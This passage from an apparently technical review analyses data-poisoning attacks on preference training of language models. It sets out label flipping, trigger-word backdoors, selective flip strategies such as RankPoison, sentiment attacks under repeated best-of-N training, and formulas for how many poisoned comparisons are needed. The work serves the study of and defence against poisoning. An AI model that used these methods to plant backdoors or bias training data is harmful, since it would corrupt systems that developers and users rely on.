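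Merging helps at every flip rate, but it isn't mainly a defence against noise. In the third round, it adds 6.9 points with clean labels, 8.7 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 5.7 at 0.3.

The theory suggests why merging would slow an attack. For a log-linear policy, averaging the weights of two models is the same as averaging their log-odds. If the reference is a plain average of all the models so far, including the original, then n rounds with the same reward shift the log-odds as much as $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ rounds with an ordinary moving reference. A one-in-a-million response with a reward lead of 0.3 at β = 0.1 would then need 56 rounds to pass a probability of one half, instead of five.

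A reference that always keeps a share of the original model limits how far the log-odds can move in total. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses the reference $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, where $\pi_t$ is the current model and α is the original model's weight. If the reward is the same in every round, the log-odds can never move by more than $1/\alpha$ times the movement of a single round. At α = ¼, the probability of the response in the example would never exceed 14%. Fu and Xue's fitted weights have no such limit, and if the data used to fit them contain false labels, an attacker may be able to influence the weights too.

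### From random noise to chosen flips

Random label flips are a poor guide to the effect of a directed attack. A flip rate of 0.1 over 12,000 comparisons flips about 1,200 labels. If honest labellers prefer some behaviour 30% of the time, random flips at this rate raise its recorded win rate only to 34%, and random flips at any rate below 0.5 cannot make it the majority choice. If the two responses differ in this behaviour in 4,000 of the pairs, an attacker who used all 1,200 flips on those pairs could raise its win rate to 60%.

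Corrections for random noise don't address this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust DPO loss that assumes every label is equally likely to be false and subtracts the expected effect of the false ones. In Fu and Xue's comparison at a flip rate of 0.1, that method scored 65.9%, well above standard iterative DPO. But in round four of the worked attack, the 88 false labels are 0.4% of the total. A correction set to that rate would treat the target's recorded 57.4% as 57.5% lowered by noise, and so would increase its lead.

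Errors that follow a pattern are a closer comparison to poisoning. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems under unreliable supervision from a 2-billion-parameter one. With DPO, accuracy fell each round, from 35.9% after the first to 34.1% after the fourth. Losses designed for random noise were less effective against these errors.

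The nearest experiment to an adaptive attack over many rounds is in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025), which repeatedly retrained an image generator on the outputs that a reward model selected, keeping 25,000 of 50,000 images per round. As with a moving reference, each round reweights the current model's outputs, and nothing ties the model to the original. Simulated users ranked ten classes of image, with aeroplanes first. The attacker wanted the generator to produce what users liked least, and chose new flips each round based on its latest outputs.

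Without an attack, the generator produced more and more aeroplanes. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, it still made a reasonable share of the two favourite classes, though results varied widely between runs. When the attacker chose which 20% to flip, the generator ended up producing mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three classes that users liked least. A single round of chosen flips left the average reward between 5.5 and 5.6, compared with 6.4 without the attack. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so the first round of the attack removed most of the gain that honest labels would have produced, and later rounds lowered the reward further.

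Wei and Zhang also mixed real photographs into the training data, which ties the generator to a fixed distribution, somewhat like a fixed reference does. This pulled the output back towards the mix of classes in the photographs, but not towards what users preferred.

The attacker does better than random noise because it chooses which labels to flip. The experiment didn't include an attacker with the same aim and budget that fixed every flip before training began, so it doesn't measure how much the attacker gained by revising its plan after each round.

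## Reward models trained on poisoned comparisons

When RLHF uses a separate reward model, a false label affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. Yang and colleagues consider this effect less direct and harder to predict than that of a false reward in a bandit. The extra step can weaken an attack, but it can also spread the attacker's error to prompts and responses that were not falsely labeled.

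### Pooled labels and exploited errors

A reward model can weaken an attack because it pools labels on similar responses, so honest labels can outweigh false ones, as with the shared features discussed earlier. If honest labellers prefer one kind of response in 70 of 100 similar comparisons, an attacker has to flip 21 labels to reverse the order. The attacker also can't directly change the scores of responses that the policy writes during training, because those scores come from the reward model rather than from people.

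An attacker who does reverse the order gains a lot, because the developer trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, including those that score highly by mistake. Training exploits such errors even when the labels are honest, so the attacker only has to add one more. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes how the true reward can rise while the policy is close to the initial model, then fall as training continues. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's own scores, but doesn't always raise the true reward. Larger reward models and more data reduce the problem.

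The attacker only has to cause that error once, because the reward model in Dong and colleagues' recipe then scores 960,000 responses without any new human labels. As with P2R, though, an attack that corrupts few labels relative to the number of responses scored may still corrupt a large share of the labels used to train the reward model.

The main experiments on poisoned reward models date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with at most 13 billion parameters. The exact poisoning rates may not hold for current systems, so the differences between stages of training are more informative.

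### From a corrupt reward model to a corrupt policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured an attack at both stages. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests that end in a secret trigger word, then marks the more harmful of two responses as better. The attack aims to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves safely unless the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr simulated this with about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, adding the trigger to the prompts and flipping the labels in a random subset.

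The table shows how often a reward model built on Llama 2 7B gave the safer response the higher score.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
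| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A developer who tested the reward model only on ordinary prompts would not detect the poisoning, even with 10% of the data poisoned. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was just as vulnerable. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 45.1% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

Rando and Tramèr then used the 7B reward models to train policies of both sizes with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. With one pass through the prompts, the backdoor appeared in the policy only when they had poisoned at least 5% of the comparisons, ten times the rate that was enough to corrupt the reward model.

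Rando and Tramèr explain the difference by noting that the attacker's prompts remain during PPO, but the policy writes the responses and the reward model scores them. A higher poisoning rate helps the attacker because it makes the reward model more confident in its false rankings. It also puts the trigger in more of the PPO prompts, which gives the policy more chances to earn a high reward for a harmful response. They also suggest, without testing it, that RLHF tolerates some poison because it already has to tolerate disagreement between annotators.

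The accuracies suggest a further reason. A reward model with 73% accuracy would drop to 27% if it reversed all its rankings. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the reward model's accuracy with the trigger is much closer to 50%, or chance, than to 27%, so harmful responses earn the policy little extra reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because the policy still behaved safely at a poisoning rate of 4%, where the reversal is nearly complete.

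A poisoning rate of 3% was sufficient when PPO ran for two passes or when the attacker poisoned only requests about murder. With two passes at 3%, the policy saw more poisoned prompts than in one pass at 5% (2,552 versus 2,127), yet the backdoor was weaker, which suggests that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. The backdoor from poisoning only murder requests had limited effect on other topics.

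For comparison, *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack on DPO that planted a backdoor by poisoning only 0.5% of the data. DPO has no separate reward model. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the reward model alone, but it is in the expected direction.

In the same experiment, the backdoor spread to new prompts and topics only after PPO. When Rando and Tramèr only fine-tuned models on the preferred responses in the poisoned data, without a reward model or PPO, it didn't spread, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Using a reward model and PPO therefore made the backdoor harder to plant, but a planted backdoor worked on a much broader range of prompts.

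All of this depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for PPO, because with separate prompts the policy would never be trained on responses to the trigger.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Rando and Tramèr gained little from selecting which comparisons to poison. Picking the conversations with the most harmful responses corrupted the reward model slightly less than picking at random at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but more at 3%. The choice of comparisons matters much more in other attacks.

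In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which would raise costs for users who pay by the token. Their attacker can see the whole dataset and flip labels, but cannot change prompts or responses. The method, RankPoison, starts with the comparisons in which the shorter response was preferred. It excludes those where a flip would most distort the reward model's safety scores, then flips the remaining ones with the largest difference in length. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 330,000 comparisons and trained LLaMA-7B with PPO.

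| Labels | Reward model scores the longer response higher | Average answer length | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.5% | 63.1 tokens | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped at random | 46.1% | 73.5 tokens | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 50.2% | 85.6 tokens | 9.9% |

Wang and colleagues drew the random flips in this table only from comparisons that the shorter response had won, so every flip favoured the longer response. The gap between RankPoison and undirected noise is therefore probably larger than the table shows. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the random flips raised average response length only from 42.3 to 42.5 tokens, while RankPoison raised it to 55.1.

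With clean labels, the reward model tended to score shorter responses higher. RankPoison, which targets length, removed that tendency without reversing it. The reward model became about as likely to score the longer response higher as the shorter one, yet the policy's answers became 36% longer. One likely reason is that the policy already writes answers of different lengths to every prompt, so PPO always has longer ones to reward. By contrast, a safely trained policy seldom writes the harmful responses that Rando and Tramèr's attack needs.

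RankPoison still needed a substantial share of the labels, about 3%, and failed at 1%. Running PPO for longer made it more effective, as it did for the backdoor. Results from the reward model didn't reliably predict how the policy would behave. Training the reward model for one pass instead of two gave it the strongest measured preference for long responses, but the resulting policy wrote the shortest answers in that comparison.

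Other traits may be easier to instil than length. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of labels to favour exclamation marks, their frequency in the model's responses rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. They also tried to defend against the length attack by discarding the 5% of comparisons with the highest training loss. This shortened the average answer from 85.6 to 76.8 tokens, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, probably because the filter also removed honest labels useful for safety.

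Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a much lower poisoning rate in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. Using LLaMA-7B and safety comparisons, they flipped 0.3% of the labels and succeeded nearly 100% of the time. An attack succeeds if the reward model scores a chosen set of target responses higher than other responses, or lower if the attacker wants to demote them. This goal is narrower than changing how the model answers every prompt, and the figure is most comparable to Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% for corrupting a reward model. Wu, Wang and colleagues also report a significant effect on the policies trained afterwards.

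Some of the attacks flip the comparisons that most resemble the target. These often matched, and sometimes beat, more complicated methods that estimate each flip's effect from gradients. This helps explain how flipping only 0.3% of the labels could be enough. In a dataset of a million comparisons, that is 3,000 labels. If only 5,000 comparisons closely resemble the target, the attacker can flip 60% of the labels that matter most.

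In their strongest setting, Wu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole dataset and the reward model's architecture. They also consider attackers who know only part of the data or must work with a substitute model. In the other areas they tested, including simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations, many attacks needed between 1% and 10% of the labels. Existing defences against data poisoning did not work consistently, and the attack in the safety experiment remained almost 100% successful despite them.

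### What repeated best-of-N training does

The experiments so far train a policy once against a poisoned reward model. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead trained for three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote 32 replies to every prompt, and they fine-tuned it on the reply that the reward model scored highest. The language model was the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, and the reward model was a 3-billion-parameter version.

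Baumgärtner and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the model to mention a company, organisation or group in a positive or negative light. The attacker cannot flip existing labels but can add comparisons with specially written replies. The researchers added 2,000 comparisons to about 44,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, a poisoning rate of 4.6%, and 3,500 to 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a rate of 1%. They also included the target replies in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the language model had seen the behaviour before the first round.

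Poisoning didn't change the reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons. But on the helpfulness data, the poisoned models scored a target reply above the human-preferred reply in 88% of cases on average, compared with 22% for a clean model. The training data contained no such comparisons, because the attacker had paired target replies only with rejected replies or with replies that expressed the opposite sentiment.

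The error also seems to have spread to names the attacker never used. When Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target with something similar, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola, the altered replies still beat the human-preferred ones 64% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of replies that mentioned the target with the intended sentiment, for five of the 24 attacks.

| Dataset | Target and sentiment | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
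|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Refugees, positive | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| Helpfulness | Shell, negative | 1.5 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 52.2 |
| Helpfulness | Pfizer, negative | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| SHP | Refugees, positive | 8.1 | 25.0 | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| SHP | Shell, negative | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Repeated training can turn a slight tendency into near-total control. In the first row, the odds of a positive mention rose by a factor of about 8 in the first round, 15 in the second and 90 in the third. As with a moving reference, each round started from the previous round's result. The attacker added nothing after the start. The reward model may have scored about 4.2 million replies (32 for each of the 44,000 prompts in each of three rounds).

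Eighteen of the 24 attacks met Baumgärtner and colleagues' criteria for success. The failures mostly involved negative sentiment, and an attack could fail even when the reward model scored target replies highly. In the last row of the table, the reward model scored target replies above the human-preferred ones 91.6% of the time, yet the behaviour faded. This may be because a reply that usually outscores one alternative can still score below the best of 31.

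The language model also has to produce the behaviour before the reward model can select it. Every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model produced the target behaviour more than 5.3% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably fail unless the clean language model already produced the behaviour that often. Best-of-32 selection can multiply a behaviour's share by at most 32 in one round, because each prompt gets only 32 replies. If training reproduces the selected replies in the same proportions, a behaviour that starts at one in a million can reach at most 3.3% after three rounds.

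Baumgärtner and colleagues tested a clean reward model but had no random-flip baseline. At each stage, they used the clean model to choose among the poisoned model's replies, without training on its choices. It rarely chose replies with the target behaviour after fine-tuning and after the first round, but it did choose them once most of the replies showed that behaviour.

### Refitting the reward model on new outputs

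In online RLHF, unlike in these experiments, the developer normally refits the reward model on people's comparisons of the latest outputs from the model being trained. Rando and Tramèr warn that their attack might behave differently with such data, since they used comparisons of responses written by other models.

Fresh honest labels can correct a reward model's errors. Wolf and colleagues ran a four-round experiment with no attacker. In each round, they collected comparisons of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then trained a new reward model. The policy exploited the reward model's errors less in later rounds but didn't stop, and most methods improved little after the third. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones.

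Keeping all the comparisons also means keeping any false ones. Whether honest labels can outvote them depends on how common the target behaviour is when people label the new responses. *Best-of-Venom* provides realistic numbers for a rough calculation. Take the attack that promoted positive mentions of refugees, in which 1,000 of the added comparisons record a target reply beating an ordinary one. Suppose the developer refits the reward model once, on the old data plus honest labels for 20,000 new pairs, and people prefer the target reply in 30% of the pairs where just one reply shows the behaviour. (The clean reward model scored positive target replies above human-preferred ones about 30% of the time.)

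| When the developer refits | Replies with the target behaviour | New pairs where just one reply shows it | Target's win rate, old and new labels combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 3.1% | 1,202 | 62% |
| After round 1 | 20.2% | 6,448 | 39% |
| After round 2 | 78.6% | 6,728 | 39% |
| After round 3 | 99.7% | 120 | 93% |

Before the first round, the behaviour is too rare for labellers to judge it often, so the false labels outnumber the honest labels against it. After one or two rounds, the poisoned policy produces enough examples for honest labellers to correct the error. By the end of the third round, nearly every reply shows the behaviour, so labellers rarely see an alternative.

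Fixing the reward model late may not fix the policy, a problem that Wolf and colleagues also saw in policies carried over between rounds. If 99.7% of replies show the target behaviour, all 32 replies to a prompt will show it about 91% of the time, and even a perfect reward model will have no other kind of reply to select. The developer could restart from the original model, or have people compare its replies with the current model's. If the original model wrote one reply in each pair after round three, about 19,300 of the 20,000 pairs would contain exactly one reply showing the behaviour, and the combined win rate would fall to 33%.

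This calculation treats the reward model as a simple tally and assumes the attacker stops after the first dataset. If the attacker keeps flipping labels, the policy's shift gives them more pairs in which to reward the behaviour, but it also gives honest labellers more chances to vote against it. None of the experiments above poisons a reward model and then refits it on fresh labels, so it isn't known how closely real training would match these numbers.

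A backdoor is harder to correct with honest comparisons, because honest annotators don't use the trigger. However many rounds the developer runs, their labels never test what the reward model does when the trigger is present. Honest comparisons may still dilute the attack. If the developer added 20,000 of them to Rando and Tramèr's dataset, the 2,127 poisoned ones would fall from 5% of the data to 3.4%, below the rate the attack needed with a single pass of PPO. That would help only if the attack depends on the proportion of poisoned comparisons rather than their number. Rando and Tramèr tested only one dataset size, so their results can't settle this.

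Some developers avoid human preferences for tasks where a program can check the answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt, as essentially immune to preference poisoning when it uses such checks, because there are no preference labels to corrupt. GRPO loses this protection when it uses a learned reward model instead, and *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes how poisoned preferences can then corrupt image generators. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not whether a reply is harmless or a recommendation is fair, so training for those qualities still tends to rely on someone's judgement.

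## Poisoning rates measured in experiments, set beside bandit budgets

Rando and Tramèr had to poison 5% of the comparisons to plant a backdoor through PPO. The attack on a two-armed RUCB learner flips about 81 labels in a million, or 0.008%. Much of this roughly 600-fold difference comes from the length of the run and the number of arms. In a run of about 42,500 duels, the number of comparisons Rando and Tramèr had, RUCB drops the rival arm after 96 duels and 67 flips, or 0.16% of all the labels in the run. With nine such rivals instead of one, the attacker needs about 600 flips, or 1.4%.

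Converting in the other direction is no easier. If the run were a thousand times longer, the attack on two-armed RUCB would need 95 flips. The backdoor might need 2.1 million poisoned comparisons if its success depends on poisoning 5% of the data, or still only 2,127 if it depends on the absolute number.

The missing quantity is the number of comparisons that bear on the attacker's target. Call it m, out of N in total. If the target honestly wins a share w of those comparisons and the attacker wants the record to show $\tilde w$, then

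$$\text{flips} = m\,(\tilde w - w), \qquad \text{poisoning rate} = \frac{m}{N}\,(\tilde w - w).$$

To raise a win rate from 30% to 60% in a million comparisons, an attacker needs 300,000 flips if every comparison bears on the target, and 300 if only a thousand do. The number of comparisons that bear on the target almost stops growing in a bandit, but in a fixed dataset with a constant mix of comparisons it grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. This is why the size of the attacks in Nika and colleagues and in Yang and colleagues grows linearly. The lower bound that Kusaka and colleagues prove on the number of flips also grows linearly, and it rises tenfold if a developer repeats every comparison ten times.

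### Selected and random flips in DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, 2024) attacked DPO with the same kind of backdoor and the same harmlessness data, which contains 42,537 comparisons. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B at β = 0.1.

One version of the attack picks the comparisons to poison at random. The other trains a model on the clean data, then poisons the comparisons with the widest gaps between DPO's implied scores for the winner and the loser. In these comparisons, the clean model's scores most strongly support the honest label.

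This ranking should work for a log-linear policy because flipping the comparisons with the widest gaps pushes hardest against the direction in which honest training moved the model. The gap for comparison $i$ is $\beta\,v_i\cdot(\theta_{\text{clean}}-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, where $v_i$ is again the winner's features minus the loser's, and a flip shifts the gradient by $\beta v_i$.

The table gives GPT-4's average harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5, for replies from the poisoned Llama 2.

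| Poisoned share | Comparisons | Random, 2 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,127 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes through the data, 212 selected comparisons did as much damage as 1,701 random ones. The paper bases its claim that 0.5% is enough on this result. After two passes, the same 212 comparisons had almost no effect. The ratings are also noisy. With random selection and five passes, 5% poisoning scored lower than 4%.

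For Mistral and Gemma, Pathmanathan and colleagues scored the replies with a reward model trained on clean data. After five passes, poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data had about half the effect of poisoning a random 4%. Poisoning a selected 1% came close to the random attack on Gemma and beat it on Mistral. One percent is therefore a safer figure for all three models than 0.5%.

The 0.5% figure that *SAFER* quotes for DPO matches this experiment, but it doesn't by itself show that a separate reward model offers much protection, because DPO needs about 4% to 5%, as PPO does, when the poisoned examples are chosen at random. The two also behaved alike when Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 10% at random. They differ in how much selecting the examples helps the attacker, since Rando and Tramèr gained little from selection with PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that learning in two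 stages weakens a selective attack, though their own PPO runs used random flips.

Without a trigger, the attack requires far more flipped labels. On Mistral, flipping the labels on 25% of the comparisons, chosen by the same ranking, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. The 25% amounts to about 10,600 flips, fifty times the 212 in the backdoor attack. Flipping half the labels at random removes all information about which response is safer, so even the selective attack only cancelled the safety training. Nearly all the unpoisoned comparisons in this dataset concern harmlessness and train the model against the attacker's goal, but none of them contains the trigger.

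Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that the backdoor is stronger at a smaller β, which agrees with the formula for the best KL-regularized policy. The lower bound on flips from Yang and colleagues does not imply the opposite, even though it divides the honest gradient at the attacker's target by 2β. Apart from the weight penalty, that gradient is itself proportional to β, so the factor cancels.

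A selective attacker needs to know a lot about the model, because the top-ranked comparisons differ from one model to another. Among the top 0.5% of comparisons, Mistral's and Gemma's lists had 22% in common, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either. The attacker also needs a model trained on the clean labels, and in an online run those labels don't exist until people have compared the latest outputs. Someone with access to the weights could rank each new batch by the current model's scores, but a labeller who sees only the two responses could not.

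### How the effect grows with the rate

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compares 22 models under two attacks, again using DPO and a trigger. In the first, the attacker rewrites the preferred responses in 3% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 comparisons, or 4,824, so that they mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration. In the second, the attacker flips 3,098 labels, 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset, to make the model worse on one trait, such as helpfulness. The attacker picks pairs that are close in overall quality but differ on that trait, which makes the flips harder to notice. Each model makes one pass through the data in batches of 32, so training takes about 5,000 gradient steps in the first attack and about 1,900 in the second.

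The effect of the same 3% poisoning rate varied widely by model and target. Averaged over four names and topics, the share of triggered replies that mentioned the chosen name or topic rose by 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. For Llama 3 8B, it rose by 6 points for Tesla and 86 points for Trump.

Fu and colleagues then varied the rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the frequency f of the mention. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fit is

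$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where r is the poisoned share. They conclude that even a very small amount of poison can change a model substantially, but this formula suggests otherwise. Each additional percentage point multiplies the frequency by about 4.2, so the effect is small at low rates and grows exponentially.

| Poisoned share | Comparisons | Replies that mention Tesla, according to the fit |
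|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 161 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 1,608 | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4,824 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 8,040 | 79% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker poisons twice as many comparisons as the RUCB attack needs over a million rounds, but gains less than one extra mention in 8,552 test replies.

For Llama 3 8B and Trump, the fit gives an impossible frequency of 189% at a 3% poisoning rate, so the curve must flatten at some point. If the log-odds, rather than the log-frequency, grow linearly with the rate, the curve looks the same while mentions are rare but levels off below 100%. The KL formula predicts this shape if each additional percentage point of poison adds the same amount to the target's reward lead. Some fits are also rough. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, the fit gives 6% at a 3% rate, while the main experiment measured 65%.

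All these runs used the same 160,800 comparisons, so the formula could equally be written with the number of poisoned comparisons, k, instead of their share, as $\log f = 0.00089\,k - 7.41$. The two versions agree on this dataset. On a dataset ten times larger, an attacker would need to poison 3% of the comparisons to get 4.5% mentions if the effect depends on the share, but only 0.3% if it depends on the number.

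The choice of trigger affected the outcome as much as the choice of model did. With Llama 3 8B as the model, Tesla as the target and a poisoning rate of 3%, eight triggers raised the frequency of Tesla mentions by 5 to 97 percentage points. Fu and colleagues observe that triggers which don't fit their context tend to work best. Unpoisoned comparisons may be part of the reason, since one of the weakest triggers was an everyday polite word that also appears in ordinary prompts, where the labels give the model no reason to mention Tesla. This can't explain every case, because an emoticon was equally weak.

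### Model size

Larger models aren't reliably more resistant to poisoning. In the Llama 2 family, the average increase in mentions fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion, but in Qwen-2.5 it mostly rose with size. The table also shows the helpfulness scores from the second attack.

| Qwen-2.5 model | Average increase in mentions | Helpfulness, clean model | Helpfulness, poisoned model with trigger |
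|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8 points | 46.0 | 10.3 |
| 1.5B | 29 points | 57.4 | 14.1 |
| 3B | 16 points | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| 7B | 31 points | 63.8 | 14.2 |
| 14B | 78 points | 65.1 | 12.0 |

The trigger reduces helpfulness more in the larger models, mainly because they are more helpful to begin with. With the trigger, all the models end up at about the same low level.

In a test on Llama 2 7B, the robust DPO loss, which corrects for randomly flipped labels, reduced the attack's average effect only from 30.0 to 28.6. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, was the most resistant of the five methods and brought the effect down to 22.7. Fu and colleagues think IPO helps because it overfits less.

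### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from a different stage of training, pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text from a large corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora of 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, so the share needed fell by a factor of about 43 from the smallest corpus to the largest.

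In these runs, larger models also trained on more text. A larger model might learn more from each poisoned document, which could offset the dilution. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of ratios of poisoned to clean data and spread the poison unevenly through training. They report the same pattern for fine-tuning.

A fixed number of false preference labels may not always be enough. A poisoned document contains the behaviour the attacker wants, whereas an attacker who controls only labels has to wait for the model to write it. In PoisonBench, when Fu and colleagues poisoned supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, the average increase in mentions rose from 4 to 86 percentage points for Phi-2 and from 43 to 95 for Llama 3 8B. The number of poisoned examples that is enough in supervised training could therefore be far too low for preference training.

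The attacks that Souly and colleagues tested are also backdoors, so we can't infer from their result how many poisoned labels would change a model's behavior on ordinary prompts, where honest data counteract the poison.

### Why a small number can be enough

A constant count looks like a bandit budget, which barely grows with the length of the run, but the reason is different. Suppose k poisoned comparisons contain a trigger and no honest comparison does. In a log-linear DPO model, give the trigger its own weight w, with a value of 1 in every poisoned comparison. The part of the loss that depends on w is

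$$k\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta w}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2,$$

where λ is the strength of the weight penalty. The number of honest comparisons doesn't appear at all. If the attacker wants the trigger to add a lead of $u = \beta w$ to the bad response, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$k = \frac{\lambda\,u\,(1+e^{u})}{\beta^2}.$$

For a lead of 1, with λ = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 372 comparisons, whether the dataset has ten thousand or ten million.

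The number of poisoned comparisons needed stays constant only if the force that pulls the weight back doesn't grow with the dataset. Many developers average the loss over all comparisons instead of summing it. If they also keep the weight penalty the same, an attacker needs 3,720 poisoned comparisons in a dataset ten times larger, so the share stays constant instead of the count. The length of training matters in a similar way. In a single pass through the data, the model trains on every poisoned comparison once. If training stops after 5,000 steps of 32 comparisons, the model trains on about 160 of 1,000 poisoned comparisons in a dataset of a million, but only about 16 in a dataset of ten million. The same applies to PPO if the developer draws a fixed number of prompts from the poisoned dataset, which may help explain why the rate seemed to matter more than the count for Rando and Tramèr.

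A bandit attack needs only a small poisoning budget because the learner soon stops collecting unpoisoned evidence. Large batches and a KL penalty to a fixed reference both weaken this advantage. Neither stops a backdoor from working, because the unpoisoned comparisons never contained the trigger. A backdoor attacker also doesn't have to watch the learner and can prepare all the poison in advance. A low poisoning rate for a backdoor is therefore not evidence that adaptive attacks on language models need only a small budget.

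Backdoors do require an attacker who can change the prompts, which a crowdworker who only compares responses to other people's prompts can't do.

### A total budget or a constant fraction

Theorists who study defences also measure corruption in two ways. RCDB, the weighted dueling-bandit algorithm described earlier, has to withstand C false labels over the whole run. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, instead consider an adversary who inspects a fixed dataset of n comparisons and then sets up to αn of the labels, where α is a constant below one half. They assume linear rewards for RLHF and a log-linear policy for DPO, both with d known features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in the estimated weights is at most of order

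$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\alpha}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right),$$

where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve, like κ for RCDB. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which more data reduce. The first doesn't depend on n. With 100 features and 1% of the labels corrupt, the two terms are both 0.1 at 10,000 comparisons. At a million, the sampling term has fallen to 0.01 and the corruption term is still 0.1.

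A total budget of C false labels fits the same formula with α = C/n. With 100 false labels, the corruption term also falls to 0.01 at a million comparisons. An attacker whose budget grows only with log n has a shrinking effect as the dataset grows, which is the opposite of what happens with UCB and RUCB.

The explanation lies in how well the data cover the features. If every combination of features has a variance of at least ξ in the comparisons, Zhou and colleagues prove a second bound, of order

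$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\xi}\left(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

With α = C/n, this falls with n as RCDB's regret per round falls with T, which is of order $d/\sqrt T + dC/T$, ignoring the slope factor. It is useful only if ξ is not too small.

In the earlier example, 20 comparisons in a million involve a brand, and an attacker flips eight of them. The poisoning rate is 0.0008%, but the variance of the brand feature is at most 0.002%, so α/ξ is at least 0.4 and the bound offers no real protection. In simple cases like this one, α/ξ is the share of the relevant comparisons that the attacker has corrupted. The theorem also requires a minimum amount of data, which would be about 3 million comparisons with 100 features and 95% confidence.

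The same ratio applies to bandit attacks. Over a million rounds, the two-armed RUCB attack flips 81 labels, which is 0.008% of all labels but 70% of the roughly 115 duels between the target and its rival. The coverage ξ is fixed in Zhou and colleagues' dataset, whereas a bandit attacker drives it towards zero.

Zhou and colleagues also find that when a developer protects labellers' privacy by flipping some labels at random, the effect of corruption depends on whether it happens before or after the flipping. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), each label has a 27% chance of being flipped, and the developer has to scale up what remains to recover the original preferences on average. This also scales up any label an intruder changes after the flipping, so that label counts for about 2.2 times as much as one from a dishonest labeller, whose answer may be flipped like everyone else's.

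### The results side by side

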